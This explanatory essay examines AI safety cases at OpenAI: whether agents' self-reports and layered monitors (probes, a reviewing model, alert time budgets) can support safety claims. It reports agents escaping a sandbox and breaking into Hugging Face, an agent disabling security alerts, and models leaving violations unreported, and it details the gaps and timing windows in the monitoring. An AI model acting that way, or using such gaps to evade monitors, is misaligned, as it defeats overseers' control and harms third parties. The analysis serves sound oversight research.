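The agent would have to report the violations that matter, but even the model that OpenAI trained to confess left some of its violations unreported. GPS records can reveal a runway detector's errors afterwards, but serious violations by an agent are rare and there is no comparable record to check for them. Tests may not provide the missing evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than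 in similar tests. The tests erred on the safe side by underestimating how often these models respected warnings, but the difference shows that a rate measured in tests may not apply in service.

A model may also be able to shape a self-report more easily than it can disguise its reasoning, because a self-report is a final output. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told more than 13 models, all now several generations old, to follow rules about wording, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The models followed such rules in 38 to 69 percent of their final outputs, but most did so in less than 10 percent of their written reasoning.

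The claim about timing fails almost by design, because a report at the end of a task comes after the action. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. If the agent had admitted this at the end of the task, the alerts would still have been off in the meantime. It might not have admitted anything, since it apparently believed it was following instructions.

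The company could support the claim about false alarms by giving the agent tasks with no opportunity for misconduct and counting its false admissions. It would have to test its own agent, because the rate of false admissions varies widely between models.

The last claim is especially weak, because further training can unpredictably change how often a model reports its failures. The company would have to measure that rate again after every update.

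Unlike the runway argument, this one also needs the claim that the self-reports reveal violations a second model could not find by reading the record of the agent's actions.

The self-reports could still help investigators, who can check each admission against the logs. A sudden rise in admissions might also be a reason for an audit. But a fall would not be reassuring, because the agent could have stopped misbehaving or only stopped reporting its misbehavior.

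### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI began applying safety cases to its own models in 2026. In July, its agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

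OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. These stages need separate arguments because a safety case, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it, is an argument about deployment in a given context. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

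*How we measure alignment* does not state a role for self-reports among its three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI plans to make the auditors' findings a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Its monitors do read a model's written reasoning along with its actions, so the company evaluates how reliably they can detect unsafe behaviour from these records, during training and before deployment.

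Internal monitors have a limited role. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest of several layers, below a reviewing model and investigating agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms, and also sends the next layer a random 5 percent of the activity they don't flag. If the probes always miss a certain kind of misconduct, this sample has about an even chance of including at least one of 14 occurrences. OpenAI monitors frontier training runs and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, most closely, and this activity skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model. The probes thus mainly save computation.

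OpenAI also has something like a time budget. NDTV Profit reports that it is moving towards checking frontier runs at least every 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they should pause the activity. In the worst case, these steps add up to 90 minutes. Monitoring is estimated to add 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored activity.

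In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but the designers knew about the incident when they built the system, so a real case in September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. A ninety-minute limit would have been short enough for the Hugging Face incident, but an agent that needed only ten minutes to do harm could do it within that limit.

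Outsiders have begun to test some of the claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements with four organisations whose assessments are to complement OpenAI's safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question corresponds to the first claim in the runway argument, that the monitor catches the errors that matter. Another, Goodfire, will study the models' internal activity. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.
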